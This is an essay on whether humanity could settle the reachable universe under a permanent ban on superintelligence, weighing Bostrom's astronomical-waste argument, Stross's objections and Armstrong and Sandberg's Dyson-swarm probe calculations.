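# Does reaching the cosmic endowment require superintelligence, or would human civilization with tool AI be enough?

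## The cosmic endowment and what a permanent ban would put at stake

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite because the universe is expanding, and the most distant galaxies are receding too fast for any spacecraft leaving today to reach them. *Cosmic endowment* (Yudkowsky 2017) puts the number of stars within reach of probes from present-day Earth at about 4 × 10²⁰, or 400 billion billion.

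The endowment matters most to longtermists. Longtermism, in its impersonal and total form, is the view that future lives count as much as present ones, so most of what is at stake lies in the far future. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) writes that trillions of years and billions of worlds are open to humanity if it learns to reach beyond Earth.

Some people who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone want to halt its development, temporarily or permanently. A longtermist can accept a pause fairly easily, since nearly all the stars in the cosmic endowment will still be within reach when it ends. The effect of a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence depends on whether humans with less capable machines could settle the stars anyway. If they could, the ban might sacrifice little of the endowment. If not, it would forfeit nearly all of it, and a longtermist would have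 to weigh that loss against the danger the ban removes.

### Superintelligence, tool AI and agents

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that plays chess better than anyone alive does not qualify, and neither would one that solved every open problem in number theory but could do nothing else. A hypothetical example is a single system that could design a starship better than any team of engineers and negotiate the treaty to fund it better than the best diplomats. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) chooses not to define the word precisely because the paper's argument doesn't depend on where the line falls. The line matters a lot for a ban, however, because it determines which machines humanity may keep.

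Tool AI is AI that answers questions, produces designs or carries out bounded tasks under human direction, and does not pursue open-ended goals of its own. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, is a clear example. It predicts shapes far better than any biologist could by hand, and it does nothing further with its predictions.

An agent is a system that chooses its own actions over time in pursuit of a goal. For example, an AI acts as an agent when a programmer tells it to repair broken software and it decides which files to read, what to change, which tests to run and when the job is finished. It can also count as tool AI if the job has limits and a person is in charge of it. "Agent" describes how a system operates and "superintelligence" describes how capable it is, so a superintelligence might be an agent or might only answer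 questions.

A probe sent to mine an asteroid forty light years away would carry a computer with a bounded task, but a human correction would take forty years to reach it. Whether that computer is still a tool under human direction depends partly on how those terms are defined, and a ban's drafters would have to define them.

### Delay against risk in "Astronomical Waste"

The standard longtermist case for patience comes from a short paper that opens by making patience look monstrous. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many lives go unlived for each moment that humanity puts off settling the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He takes the supercluster to hold about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform perhaps 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer. The number of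 simulated human minds that could run at the same time is then

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom converts to about 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a person, he also calculates the loss for biological humans alone. Ten billion of them around each star would make 10²³ people at a time, and a one-second delay would still mean more than 10¹³ fewer lives.

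Counting this as a loss depends on some assumptions about value. The lives must be worth living, which Bostrom considers a modest assumption for a civilization that can travel between galaxies. A person's welfare also must not count for less because many other happy people exist or because that person lives later. He argues that these conditions can be relaxed somewhat. Someone who values noble character, relationships and beauty as well as pleasure reaches the same conclusion if those goods add up across people, and a moderate discount on future goods need not overturn it.

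Bostrom admits that the argument so far reads like a case for the greatest possible haste, but he then compares the loss from arriving late with the loss from never arriving. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people alive today could cause or prevent would last years or decades. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

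The paper gives the figure without a derivation, but a simple reconstruction yields it. Let *V* be the value of a future in which humanity settles the stars, and suppose that this value accrues evenly over *T* years. A delay of *d* years then costs about *V* × *d*/*T*. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by *p* gains about *V* × *p*. Waiting is worthwhile whenever

*p* > *d*/*T*.

With *T* at one billion years and *p* at one percentage point, the break-even delay is 10 million years, and a longer *T* would lengthen it. A century's pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than one part in ten million. Bostrom estimates that the same century of delay would forgo 10³⁸ lives, but this is a small share of an enormous total.

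This sum leaves out the galaxies that become unreachable while humanity waits, but *The Precipice* puts that yearly loss at only about one part in five billion. The sum also assumes that the future ends at a fixed date, so that every year of delay comes off the total. Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, argues that whether faster progress is good depends crucially on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. Likewise, if a century's delay at the start pushes the end back by a century too, almost nothing is lost, and the case for patience is stronger than Bostrom made it. The benefit of delay is less certain, because cutting risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years only if a civilization that escapes the danger lasts for something like a billion.

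The person-affecting view, by contrast, counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. Those people will die of old age during a long delay, so Bostrom finds that even a high probability of AI catastrophe is often worth accepting from their standpoint.

### Why a ban that never ends differs from a pause

Many writers use "astronomical waste" for the loss that extinction would bring. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* reserves that phrase for the loss from delay and suggests "astronomical stakes" for the loss from failure. The distinction is useful here because a pause causes only the loss from delay, while a permanent ban may also cause the loss from failure.

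An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. In 2003 Bostrom defined existential risk to cover outcomes that either destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* includes permanent stagnation as one class of existential catastrophe. In that class humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, by which Bostrom means capabilities that give close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. A stagnant civilization could be peaceful and comfortable for as long as it lasted. In the sum above, however, its delay *d* is as long as *T*, and it forgoes all of *V* except whatever happens around one star.

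Ord reaches the same conclusion from a different definition. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, he describes humanity's potential as the set of all futures that people could still bring about, and measures it by the best of those that are realistically attainable. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys almost all of that value. Extinction does this by shrinking the set to a single future. Talking to Andy Fitch, Ord gave two examples in which people survive: a ruined world whose people remain foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that humanity can never escape.

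A well-run Earth under a permanent ban resembles neither. *The Precipice* describes dystopias with "little or no value", which hardly fits a planet of healthy, free people who happen never to leave it. Such a world would count as an existential catastrophe only under the general definition, by comparison with what those people's descendants might have had, though many longtermists consider that enough. The essay *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* states that permanent stagnation would be an existential risk, but adds that effective altruists tend to worry more about catastrophes from new technology.

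*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* proposes that a permanent loss is an existential catastrophe only if humanity loses the vast majority of its potential, and puts smaller permanent losses in a separate category. By that standard, a ban that kept humanity within the solar system until the Sun died would be an existential catastrophe, while one that made humanity lose a tenth of the reachable galaxies would be a serious and lasting harm of the lesser kind.

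For a longtermist, a permanent ban therefore differs from a pause in kind, not just in length. A pause slightly delays the futures that require superintelligence, while a permanent ban rules them all out. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on which futures remain, and especially on whether people with tool AI could still settle the stars.

A treaty with no expiry date is not yet a permanent ban, because a later generation could repeal it. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a treaty of unlimited duration, still seem to favor building superintelligence eventually. On Ord's definition, such a treaty does not destroy humanity's potential as long as repeal remains a real possibility. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses defining catastrophe by a loss of expected value instead. On that definition, a treaty could do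 great damage on the day it was signed, if it made eventual repeal unlikely enough and if superintelligence were probably the only way to reach the stars.

Some people will not accept that staying on Earth would be a catastrophe for humanity. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field that studies existential risks, traces that idea to a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Ord would answer that concern for the future also has other roots, such as a duty to pass on what earlier generations built. That duty is a good reason to prevent extinction but a weaker reason to prevent stagnation, because a civilization that stayed on Earth for as long as the planet was habitable would keep passing on its inheritance. The claim that a permanent ban could be an existential catastrophe therefore seems to depend on the impersonal, total view, and it has little force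 for people who reject that view.

### What counts as reaching the endowment

People who disagree about whether humans could "reach the stars" often have different standards of success in mind. The least demanding is to launch probes that arrive. *The Precipice* lists four phases in a voyage that would truly expand humanity's potential: acceleration, surviving the trip, deceleration, and building a base of operations at the destination. A probe that takes photographs as it flies past needs only the first two, and it reaches the endowment without using any of it.

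Founding lasting settlements takes all four phases, and then the base must grow into a society that can maintain its own machinery and eventually send out ships. Even if a thousand probes founded settlements that survived for a generation, all of those settlements could later fail.

The most demanding standard is to use the resources as fully as physics allows. Bostrom (2014), in *How big is the cosmic endowment*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence*, estimates how many people could live at successive steps toward that standard. He starts with a billion people on each planet that is habitable or could become so. Taking apart the other planets to build new Earths would raise the number by at least a couple of orders of magnitude. Replacing planets with O'Neill cylinders, which are large rotating habitats in open space, would add many more people, and digital minds, which run on computers,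 would add many more again.

Settling the universe can fall far short of using it fully. "Astronomical Waste" gives a biological estimate of 10²³ people at a time and a digital one of 10³⁸. If value is proportional to the number of lives, a civilization of biological humans around every star in the supercluster would realize about one part in 10¹⁵ of what was possible there, and on a strict reading of the definitions above, that outcome would be an existential catastrophe. Many people will take this as a reason to distrust either the counting or the definition. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* offers a way to resist the conclusion by disputing Dichotomy, the assumption that futures divide sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. If a human-settled universe could be worth, say, a third of the best possible one, then sorting futures into catastrophes and successes leaves out most of what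 a longtermist would want to know about a ban.

### Which humans

"Human civilization" is an equally broad term. It can mean unmodified humans, with bodies and brains much like those of people today; enhanced humans, whom genetic engineering or some other intervention has made smarter or longer-lived; or emulated humans, whose brains have been scanned in enough detail to run as software. As an example of enhancement, Bostrom says Yudkowsky and Soares suggest creating a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses to guide the planet through the transition to superintelligence.

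Ord uses "humanity" to include all of these. He told the Future of Life Institute that Homo sapiens will probably change into something else unless people work hard to prevent it, and that he would count digital successors so long as they could fulfill humanity's potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes a passage in which he asks readers to count as "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to.

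The answer to the main question can depend on both the kind of human and the standard of success. Unmodified humans can launch a probe without leaving home. To found a settlement, they must either survive a very long voyage or have machines raise children at the destination. They cannot fill a star-sized computer with minds, because their own minds do not run on computers. Enhanced humans who lived for thousands of years would find the voyage easier to bear but would still need air, food and room. Emulated humans have the best prospects by every standard, because they could travel as stored data and wake up in hardware that a probe had built on arrival.

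Emulated humans also make a ban hard to define. An emulated engineer running a thousand times faster than a biological one would do a century of thinking in about five weeks, and a million copies could work side by side. At some speed and number, such a group would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Exempting it from the ban might therefore allow superintelligence, but banning it would rule out the kind of human best suited to settling the universe.

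## The case that settling the universe needs superintelligence

Some longtermists believe that giving up advanced AI for good would be almost as bad for humanity as extinction. To settle another star, they argue, people need a ship that can reach a useful fraction of the speed of light and then stop, equipment that works for decades or centuries without spare parts from home, and factories that can build more factories out of rock at the destination. Failure to solve any one of these problems would prevent settlement, and they doubt that human minds could ever solve them all unaided.

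Distance adds to the difficulty. Even at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun at 4.2 light years, a machine could not wait for instructions from Earth. It would have to find and fix its own faults, choose where to mine, and decide when to build the next ship. How intelligent its controller must be is a separate question.

The civilization must also survive until it is ready to leave Earth. Asteroids, engineered diseases and ecological collapse could end it first, and proponents think managing such dangers across a whole planet takes better foresight and coordination than humans have. Bostrom expects that, without superintelligence, existential risk will probably rise as other powerful technologies appear. He thinks an aligned superintelligence could counter new bioweapons, help states avoid war and advise on the likely effects of decisions that affect the whole world.

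If all this is right, a permanent ban would keep humanity on Earth until some disaster wiped it out. If ten billion people at a time lived there for another 100,000 years, each for a century, there would be 10¹³ more lives. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster could support 10²³ biological humans at a time, which gives 10³⁰ lives over a billion years. Staying on Earth would therefore yield one part in 10¹⁷ of those lives. Anyone who values the future by adding up lives will find this almost as bad as extinction today. The calculation is hard to fault on those terms, so the argument depends on whether a ban really would keep humanity on Earth.

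### Charles Stross on human settlers

The science fiction author Charles Stross has argued that biological humans are very unlikely to settle other stars. In *The High Frontier, Redux* (2007), he shrinks the distance from the Earth to the Sun to one centimeter. On that scale, Neptune, which the Voyager 2 spacecraft took 12 years to reach, is 30 centimeters from the Sun, and Proxima Centauri is more than two and a half kilometers away.

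Stross then works out the least energy that could carry one person there. He allows 2,000 kilograms for an astronaut, a capsule with perfect life support, and a kit of self-copying machines that could rebuild an industrial civilization on arrival. To finish the trip in 42 years, the capsule must travel at a tenth of the speed of light, or 3 × 10⁷ meters per second. Its kinetic energy is then

½ × 2,000 × (3 × 10⁷)² = 9 × 10¹⁷ joules.

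Slowing down takes as much energy again, for a total of about 2 × 10¹⁸ joules. Stross compares this to 400 megatons of nuclear explosions, or roughly five days of the world's electricity.

A generation ship, whose passengers live and die on board so that their descendants can arrive, needs even more energy. Stross imagines one carrying 200 people, with ten tons of ship each, for 420 years at a hundredth of the speed of light. The ship has a thousand times the capsule's mass, and its lower speed cuts the energy per ton by only a factor of a hundred, so it takes ten times as much energy. He adds that humanity has no record of building societies that stay stable for so long.

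These sums make interstellar travel look expensive, but they do not show that it is beyond human ability. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the capsule's energy would cost about $28 billion, which is less than governments have spent on the International Space Station. The real cost would be far higher, because Stross assumes that all the energy goes into moving the capsule and that the capsule carries no fuel. He also cannot see where such a power system would come from. But a civilization could meet a much higher cost by growing richer, even if it became no more intelligent.

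The essay drew a large response. *Interstellar Conundrum* (2007), a post on a blog about interstellar flight, accepts that much of the essay is true. Stross wrote in a Slashdot comment (2007) that he considers space settlement very difficult without breakthroughs that nobody can count on, but not impossible.

Nick Beckstead, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later interviewed Stross as one of the best-informed pessimists he could find. Beckstead's notes list several further obstacles, including cosmic radiation, which would give travelers cancer. A settlement that stays in one place could shelter behind thick rock, perhaps inside a hollowed-out asteroid, but a ship has to accelerate all the shielding it carries. Magnetic shields would weigh less, but Stross recalled that they need currents of millions of amps. Better medical protection against cancer might partly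 make up for inadequate shielding.

Habitable places are also rare. Stross estimates that an unprotected human could live in probably less than 0.1% of all the places and times in Earth's history and future. Oceans cover most of the surface, much of the land is too cold, and for most of the planet's past the air held too little oxygen. If Earth is so rarely suitable, a planet around another star is unlikely to be ready for people. This is a serious problem for settlers who want to live unprotected on a planet's surface, but much less of one for people who build rotating habitats to live in.

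### An industrial base and someone to pay for it

A colony that could outlast Earth would have to make everything Earth makes for it, including computer chips, medicines and the machines that produce them. *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes a 2010 essay in which Stross estimated that it takes between 100 million and one billion people just to keep present technology going. He later told Beckstead that industrial civilization "probably requires at least a billion people", making his earlier upper limit the minimum. He could not see how a colony could replace industrial civilization with fewer than hundreds of thousands of people.

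Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reproduces part of his reasoning. Civil aviation alone may involve half a million people. A specialty with only 500 experts has to train about 20 newcomers a year to replace those who leave, and needs people to teach them. Thousands of such specialties depend on one another, so a small colony cannot get by with one expert of each kind.

Stross's estimate of a billion people is rough. He added up the populations of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. That total reflects who takes part in the industrial economy now, including people who sell insurance or design handbags, and does not show how few people could run one. A colony would not need airlines, but it would need a life-support industry, which Earth does not.

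The idea that small societies lose technology has some independent support. Farrell (2010), in *The Tasmania Effect*, connects Stross's estimate with work by the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. After rising seas separated Tasmania from mainland Australia, its people gradually gave up some of their more complex tools. The usual explanation is that too few people remained for each generation to learn every difficult skill from a good teacher. Farrell warns that the theory seems to rest more on modeling than on empirical evidence. The theory also concerns skills that people learn by watching one another. A colony with complete technical files should forget less, even if manuals leave out much of what a good technician knows.

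Finance may be a harder problem than design. Stross told Beckstead that no existing institution works well for an unprecedented venture that takes decades or centuries to pay off. His essay argues that a colony at another star would have no economic effect on Earth apart from the cost of sending it. He is almost as doubtful about settlements inside the solar system. Crews on North Atlantic oil platforms work a long shift and then go home. He expects space industry to follow the same pattern, with robots doing most of the labor.

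Superintelligence would not remove this obstacle directly, because it could not send a ship faster than light or make a distant colony profitable to the people who paid for it. It could make the expedition cheap enough that nobody needed a return, but ordinary automation could do the same if it made a civilization rich enough. Stross also acknowledges that people may try to settle space for ideological reasons, and those people would not be looking for a profit.

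### Advanced AI is not the same as superintelligence

Stross is far more hopeful about machines. He told Beckstead that with either advanced AI or uploads (emulated humans), he saw no insurmountable obstacle to interstellar settlement, which might spread at close to the speed of light. He does not assume that either technology is possible. For example, digital copies of people may never work if the mind is inherently analog or quantum.

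His optimism is consistent with his objections, since a computer needs no air or food, can be switched off for the voyage, and can operate on a planet where nothing could grow. The industrial base also becomes much easier to maintain. Once one machine has the skills of a chip designer or a metallurgist, a thousand others can get them by copying a file, so no specialty needs 20 new apprentices a year.

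None of these advantages requires greater than human intelligence. A million emulated humans of ordinary ability, running at ordinary speed, would have all of them. Stross's case therefore supports the claim that settlers should be digital, or at least have machines that can do the work of a whole industrial workforce, but not the claim that anyone in the expedition must be superintelligent.

The longtermist argument has the same gap. When its proponents specify a minimum, they require AI that can plan and has strategic awareness, meaning that it understands how gaining or losing power over people and its surroundings would affect what it can achieve. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. "Advanced" means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring considerable power today, such as scientific research or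 engineering. An APS system could be superb at designing engines but poor at diplomacy, so it need not be a superintelligence.

An APS system may not be tool AI either, since it can make and carry out long plans without human direction. There is a wide range of machines between tools and superintelligence that can run a mine, a factory or a shipyard alone and are about as clever as a good human engineer. The difficulties of distance and labor are good reasons to think settlers would want one of these machines.

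Other statements about a future without AI blur the same distinction. Bostrom told IBTimes UK that it would be a "great tragedy" if nobody ever developed human-level AI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. In January 2024 H.F., a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why humanity could not accept life without smarter-than-human machines, and reported that most of the effective altruists they had talked to considered such a future undesirable or at best suboptimal. But the future H.F. described lasted more than 10,000 years and also had no mind uploading, no major life extension and little progress even in narrow AI. Someone could reject that future and still be content to give up superintelligence alone.

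### What would make superintelligence necessary

One argument for needing superintelligence is that some part of settling the universe is too hard for any number of human-level minds. A person can hold fewer than ten items in working memory, whereas a machine might keep track of millions. If a starship's parts all affected one another so that nobody could split the design into smaller problems, a large team might fail where one much greater mind would succeed.

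This is possible, but it needs an example. No single person could design an airliner from scratch, but companies build airliners by dividing the work among thousands of people. Propulsion, shielding, life support and self-copying factories all look like problems that engineers could divide this way. To show that settlement needs superintelligence, a proponent would have to identify a component that engineers could not divide this way.

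Proponents more often argue that advanced AI could greatly speed up projects that might take people millennia, which implies that people would eventually finish them without it. In a future of a billion years, a delay of 10,000 years would use up about one part in 100,000 of the available time. The loss is that small only if the civilization survives the delay and keeps inventing, so Bostrom's concern about rising risk matters more here than the difficulty of the engineering. Bostrom also claims that superintelligence could reduce other dangers, but this would make superintelligence necessary only if nothing weaker could contain those dangers for long enough.

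A more direct reason is that humans might face alien rivals. If a civilization with superintelligence reached the same galaxies, humans who had forbidden superintelligence would probably be unable to defend what they had settled. Even a large number of competent human-level machines might not be enough. However, this danger depends on aliens existing and expanding. Since nobody has already taken over the solar system, any civilization spreading at near the speed of light probably began very far away, perhaps more than 100 million light years from here. Humans might fill thousands of galaxies before meeting it. Some people who raise this danger also expect that humans of present-day intelligence would eventually settle a great many stars if left alone and free to keep branching out.

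A ban on superintelligence could also be worded to cover less capable machines that can run an entire industrial economy by themselves. Such machines could presumably do AI research too, so a world full of them would be close to developing superintelligence. People who wanted the ban to hold forever would therefore have a strong reason to prohibit them.

Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of a proposal for keeping AI a human tool, draws roughly this line. It recommends blocking uncontrollable artificial general intelligence and superintelligence while building many other kinds of AI. It proposes this "at least for a while", not permanently. But a permanent ban that drew the same line could outlaw the autonomous machines that Stross thinks could settle the stars. Even if they were no smarter than their designers, no one on Earth could control them at such distances.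 Unless the ban made an exception for emulated humans, the only legal settlers would be biological people with tool AI.

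## The case that humans with tool AI are enough

Biological settlers with tool AI would be slow, but a civilization with millions of years has time to be slow. The main question is whether it could ever build the machines it would need. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) make the most detailed argument that it could. In *Eternity in six hours*, they calculate that launching a small probe at every galaxy humanity could ever reach would take at most six hours of the Sun's energy output.

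They wrote the paper to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens in a universe with so many places for them to live. If humans could travel between galaxies with modest resources, aliens could too, and those from millions of other galaxies should have had time to get here. The case for human settlers needs only the claim that humans could make such trips with modest resources.

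### Two assumptions about future technology

Armstrong and Sandberg use exploratory engineering, the search for machines that nobody can build yet but that known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly make. They admit that showing a machine is physically possible is much easier than saying when or whether anyone could build it, so they make two assumptions.

The first is that, in the long run, humans can reproduce any natural process under their own control. Bacteria copy themselves and brains think, so Armstrong and Sandberg expect people to have self-copying machines and artificial intelligence "over the next few millennia, one way or another". These abilities might come from reprogrammed living cells or modified animal brains instead of computer-controlled robots.

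The second is that people can automate any task a person can perform, including building new machines and factories. If so, the size of a project is no longer a barrier in itself. Machines that build more machines might quickly dismantle a planet, a job that workers could never finish by hand.

The second assumption follows almost entirely from the first. A brain is a natural object that can design a factory, so if people can eventually copy whatever nature does, they can eventually build a machine that designs factories. This seems reasonable over thousands of years, since no known law of physics limits such abilities to living tissue. But the argument holds only if the civilization keeps doing research until it succeeds.

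### Taking Mercury apart

Launching probes at other galaxies takes far more power than Earth's industry produces, so the plan begins with a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The material comes from Mercury. Half of the planet's mass, made into reflectors, would surround the Sun at Mercury's distance with a layer weighing 3.92 kilograms per square meter. An iron layer of that weight would be half a millimeter thick, which is more than a mirror needs.

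Dismantling Mercury takes an enormous amount of energy, but solar collectors built from the planet's material can supply most of it. The plan starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on the surface. They power machines that mine material and launch it into orbit, where factories turn it into more collectors. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight falling on a collector becomes usable power and that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material off the planet. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, and it takes five years to process it and put it in place. A rough calculation shows how fast the loop grows. Sunlight near Mercury carries about 9,000 watts per square meter, so the first panels yield 3 × 10⁹ watts, of which the launchers get 3 × 10⁸. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury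 takes about 9 × 10⁶ joules. The launchers can therefore lift

3 × 10⁸ ÷ (9 × 10⁶) ≈ 33 kilograms per second,

or about 5 billion kilograms in five years. Half of that makes roughly 670 square kilometers of collectors. If every five-year step multiplied the area by 670, six steps would be enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg, who follow the process continuously, find that it takes 31 years and 85 days, and that most of the planet disappears in the last four years.

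The exact numbers matter much less than whether each set of collectors can power the production of a larger one. If each step multiplied the area by only ten, the job would take 17 steps, or 85 years. In his talk *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong (2018) called this feedback loop the main assumption, because without exponential growth nobody could take Mercury apart in a reasonable time. He guessed that the whole world could build the first square kilometer of collectors in about 15 years if it wanted to. Nobody yet has an automated industry that could use those collectors to make the next 670.

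### The energy to reach every galaxy

Once the swarm is in place, coilguns (rows of electromagnets) or lasers push the probes up to speed, and each probe carries a rocket only for braking. Armstrong and Sandberg consider two versions of the replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself. One weighs 30 grams and works somewhat like a seed. The other, from a much more conservative 1980 design, weighs 500 tonnes.

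Take the small replicator with a fission rocket. Stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light requires a 35-tonne probe, nearly all of it fuel, and launching that probe takes 4.87 × 10²⁰ joules. Two probes for each galaxy within range makes 231 million probes, so the total is

4.87 × 10²⁰ × 2.31 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.13 × 10²⁹ joules.

If the swarm captures a third of the Sun's output and the launchers waste half of that, the launch takes about 30 minutes. Faster probes can reach more galaxies, but the total energy also depends on how much each probe weighs.

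| Braking method | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 24 minutes | 754 years |

With a less efficient swarm, these times would be longer but still short on a cosmic scale. Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, estimates that a swarm would capture 0.74% to 2.77% of the Sun's output. At that efficiency, the six-hour launch would take three to eleven days.

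The figures for 500-tonne replicators are more relevant to a civilization without superintelligence, because the heavy design would be easier to invent. But those figures count only the energy needed, not the fuel. Each heavy fission probe would weigh nearly 600 million tonnes including fuel, and the whole fleet would need more than 10²⁰ kilograms of uranium. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury has about 3 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, enough for only about 5,000 of these probes. A civilization with heavy replicators and fission rockets therefore could not send one to every galaxy at once. It could send a few thousand to large clusters of galaxies, and each could build and launch more after it arrived. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest launching in stages like this to save energy.

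Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency as one of the two weakest points in their design. Halving a rocket's exhaust speed squares the ratio of the probe's launch mass to the mass it delivers. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg told Luke Muehlhauser that a fusion reactor 45% less efficient would stretch the launch of the 500-tonne replicators to a billion years. A similar shortfall would lengthen the 30-gram launch from six hours to perhaps 15 years. So a civilization with crude, heavy replicators needs better engines than one with tiny replicators, unless it finds another way to brake. Sandberg thinks magnetic sails, which slow a ship by pushing against the thin gas between the stars, are worth considering seriously. One published estimate is that such a sail could stop a probe from 99% of light speed in about two centuries.

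The other weak point is dust. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing little more than a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe, so Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 probes to each galaxy and expect one to arrive. If large grains were ten times as common as they assume, unshielded probes would have trouble getting beyond the Local Group (the Milky Way and its nearest neighbors). Dust inside the Milky Way can be millions of times denser than the dust between galaxies, but Sandberg believes shielding could protect probes from it. Ships traveling below a tenth of light speed would need much less shielding.

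### Ships with people on board

A von Neumann probe can have a human crew. Armstrong and Sandberg include a spaceship carrying several human couples, life support, large databases and a factory, since its crew could mine their destination, raise children and build more ships. The crew supplies the intelligence, so the ship needs nothing more than tool AI. But Armstrong and Sandberg consider such a ship impractical. It would weigh thousands of tonnes, its passengers would have to get along for a very long time, and, as Armstrong points out, it could copy itself only as fast as children grow up.

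A low speed keeps the ship's launch mass manageable. Suppose the ship weighs 5,000 tonnes on arrival and travels at 5% of the speed of light, reaching Proxima Centauri in 84 years. With the exhaust speed that Armstrong and Sandberg assume for fission, its launch mass need only be about 3.5 times its final mass, or 18,000 tonnes. Accelerating the ship takes 2 × 10²¹ joules, roughly four times the world's energy use in 2008. No government could pay for this today, but a Dyson swarm would supply the energy in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

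People could help build the swarm too. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) describes an industrial colony that grows by repeated doubling, along with its human population. When the colony has about a trillion tons of structures and machinery, it includes a billion people. After another 30 to 33 doublings, it becomes a Dyson swarm of space habitats with room for about 10¹⁶ people. Even if each doubling took 30 years, this last stage would take only about a thousand years.

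However, crews probably could not settle much beyond the Milky Way. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so a ship moving at half the speed of light would have to support successive generations for five million years. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, roughly a billionth of the number in the cosmic endowment. To reach the rest, a civilization needs ships that can lie dormant for millions of years and machines that start work by themselves on arrival. The ships might carry frozen embryos or scanned minds, but at first no engineer would be awake to direct the machines.

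### How capable the AI must be

Armstrong and Sandberg never specify how capable those machines have to be. In his talk, Armstrong assumed only "some form of AI". But their assumptions suggest an upper limit. They assume that people can copy nature, which has produced minds as good as the best human engineers but, as far as anyone knows, no superintelligence. That assumption therefore supports human-level AI at most, and their calculations don't require anything more capable.

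This is good evidence that settling the universe does not require superintelligence. It is weaker evidence that tool AI is enough, because it assumes a machine that can perform any human task without supervision, which a strict ban might well prohibit.

Sandberg suspects that much simpler machines would be enough. He told Muehlhauser that "even lower order intelligence might be adequate", since many animals build elaborate structures and navigate complex surroundings without much general intelligence. But unlike a beaver, which builds dams in the kind of river its ancestors knew, a probe may land on rock that nobody has examined. Sandberg listed the AI needs of space mining among the studies that should be done, and gave the topic the lowest of his three priority levels.

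Even if an insect's brain could operate such a replicator, designing it might take far more intelligence. Armstrong and Sandberg implicitly answer this by assuming a horizon of several millennia, which gives human engineers perhaps a hundred generations to work on the design.

### Bostrom's wise singleton

A more general argument does not depend on the design of any machine. In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines the wise-singleton sustainability threshold as the minimum capability a civilization must start with to acquire everything else it needs. A set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if a patient actor who understands existential risk and faces no intelligent opposition could start from it and eventually settle and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe.

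The actor is a "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, but it could also be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces.

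Bostrom thinks a wise singleton above a low threshold of capability would almost certainly keep advancing to some extremely high level, because each gain in capability would make extinction less likely and further gains easier. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for an online reading group, reports his view that present human intelligence is sufficient. He reasons that natural dangers such as asteroids are small over the relevant period, so a singleton with today's technology could go slowly. It could first improve its schools, information technology and ways of making collective decisions. It would put off nanotechnology, synthetic biology and machine intelligence until it had thoroughly reviewed its options.

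He even suggests that humans may have passed the threshold 20,000 years ago, with stone axes and fire, though he admits this is odd to say of people who had no realistic chance of forming a singleton.

This argument supports a pause better than it supports a permanent ban. Bostrom's wise singleton delays machine intelligence but does not renounce it. A civilization above the threshold has some route to the stars, but that route might include building superintelligence once it is safe. The case for a permanent ban also requires a route without superintelligence. Armstrong and Sandberg offer one, though it relies on machines and they don't specify how intelligent those machines are.

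### Patience and coordination

Bostrom himself notes that humanity is neither a singleton nor, in his sense, wise. Rival states may rush to build a dangerous technology for fear that others will get it first, even if all of them would prefer to wait. Given the low threshold, the main difficulty is therefore patience and coordination rather than intelligence. If humans could acquire those only with a superintelligence's help, they would still need one to reach the stars, even though they could do the engineering alone.

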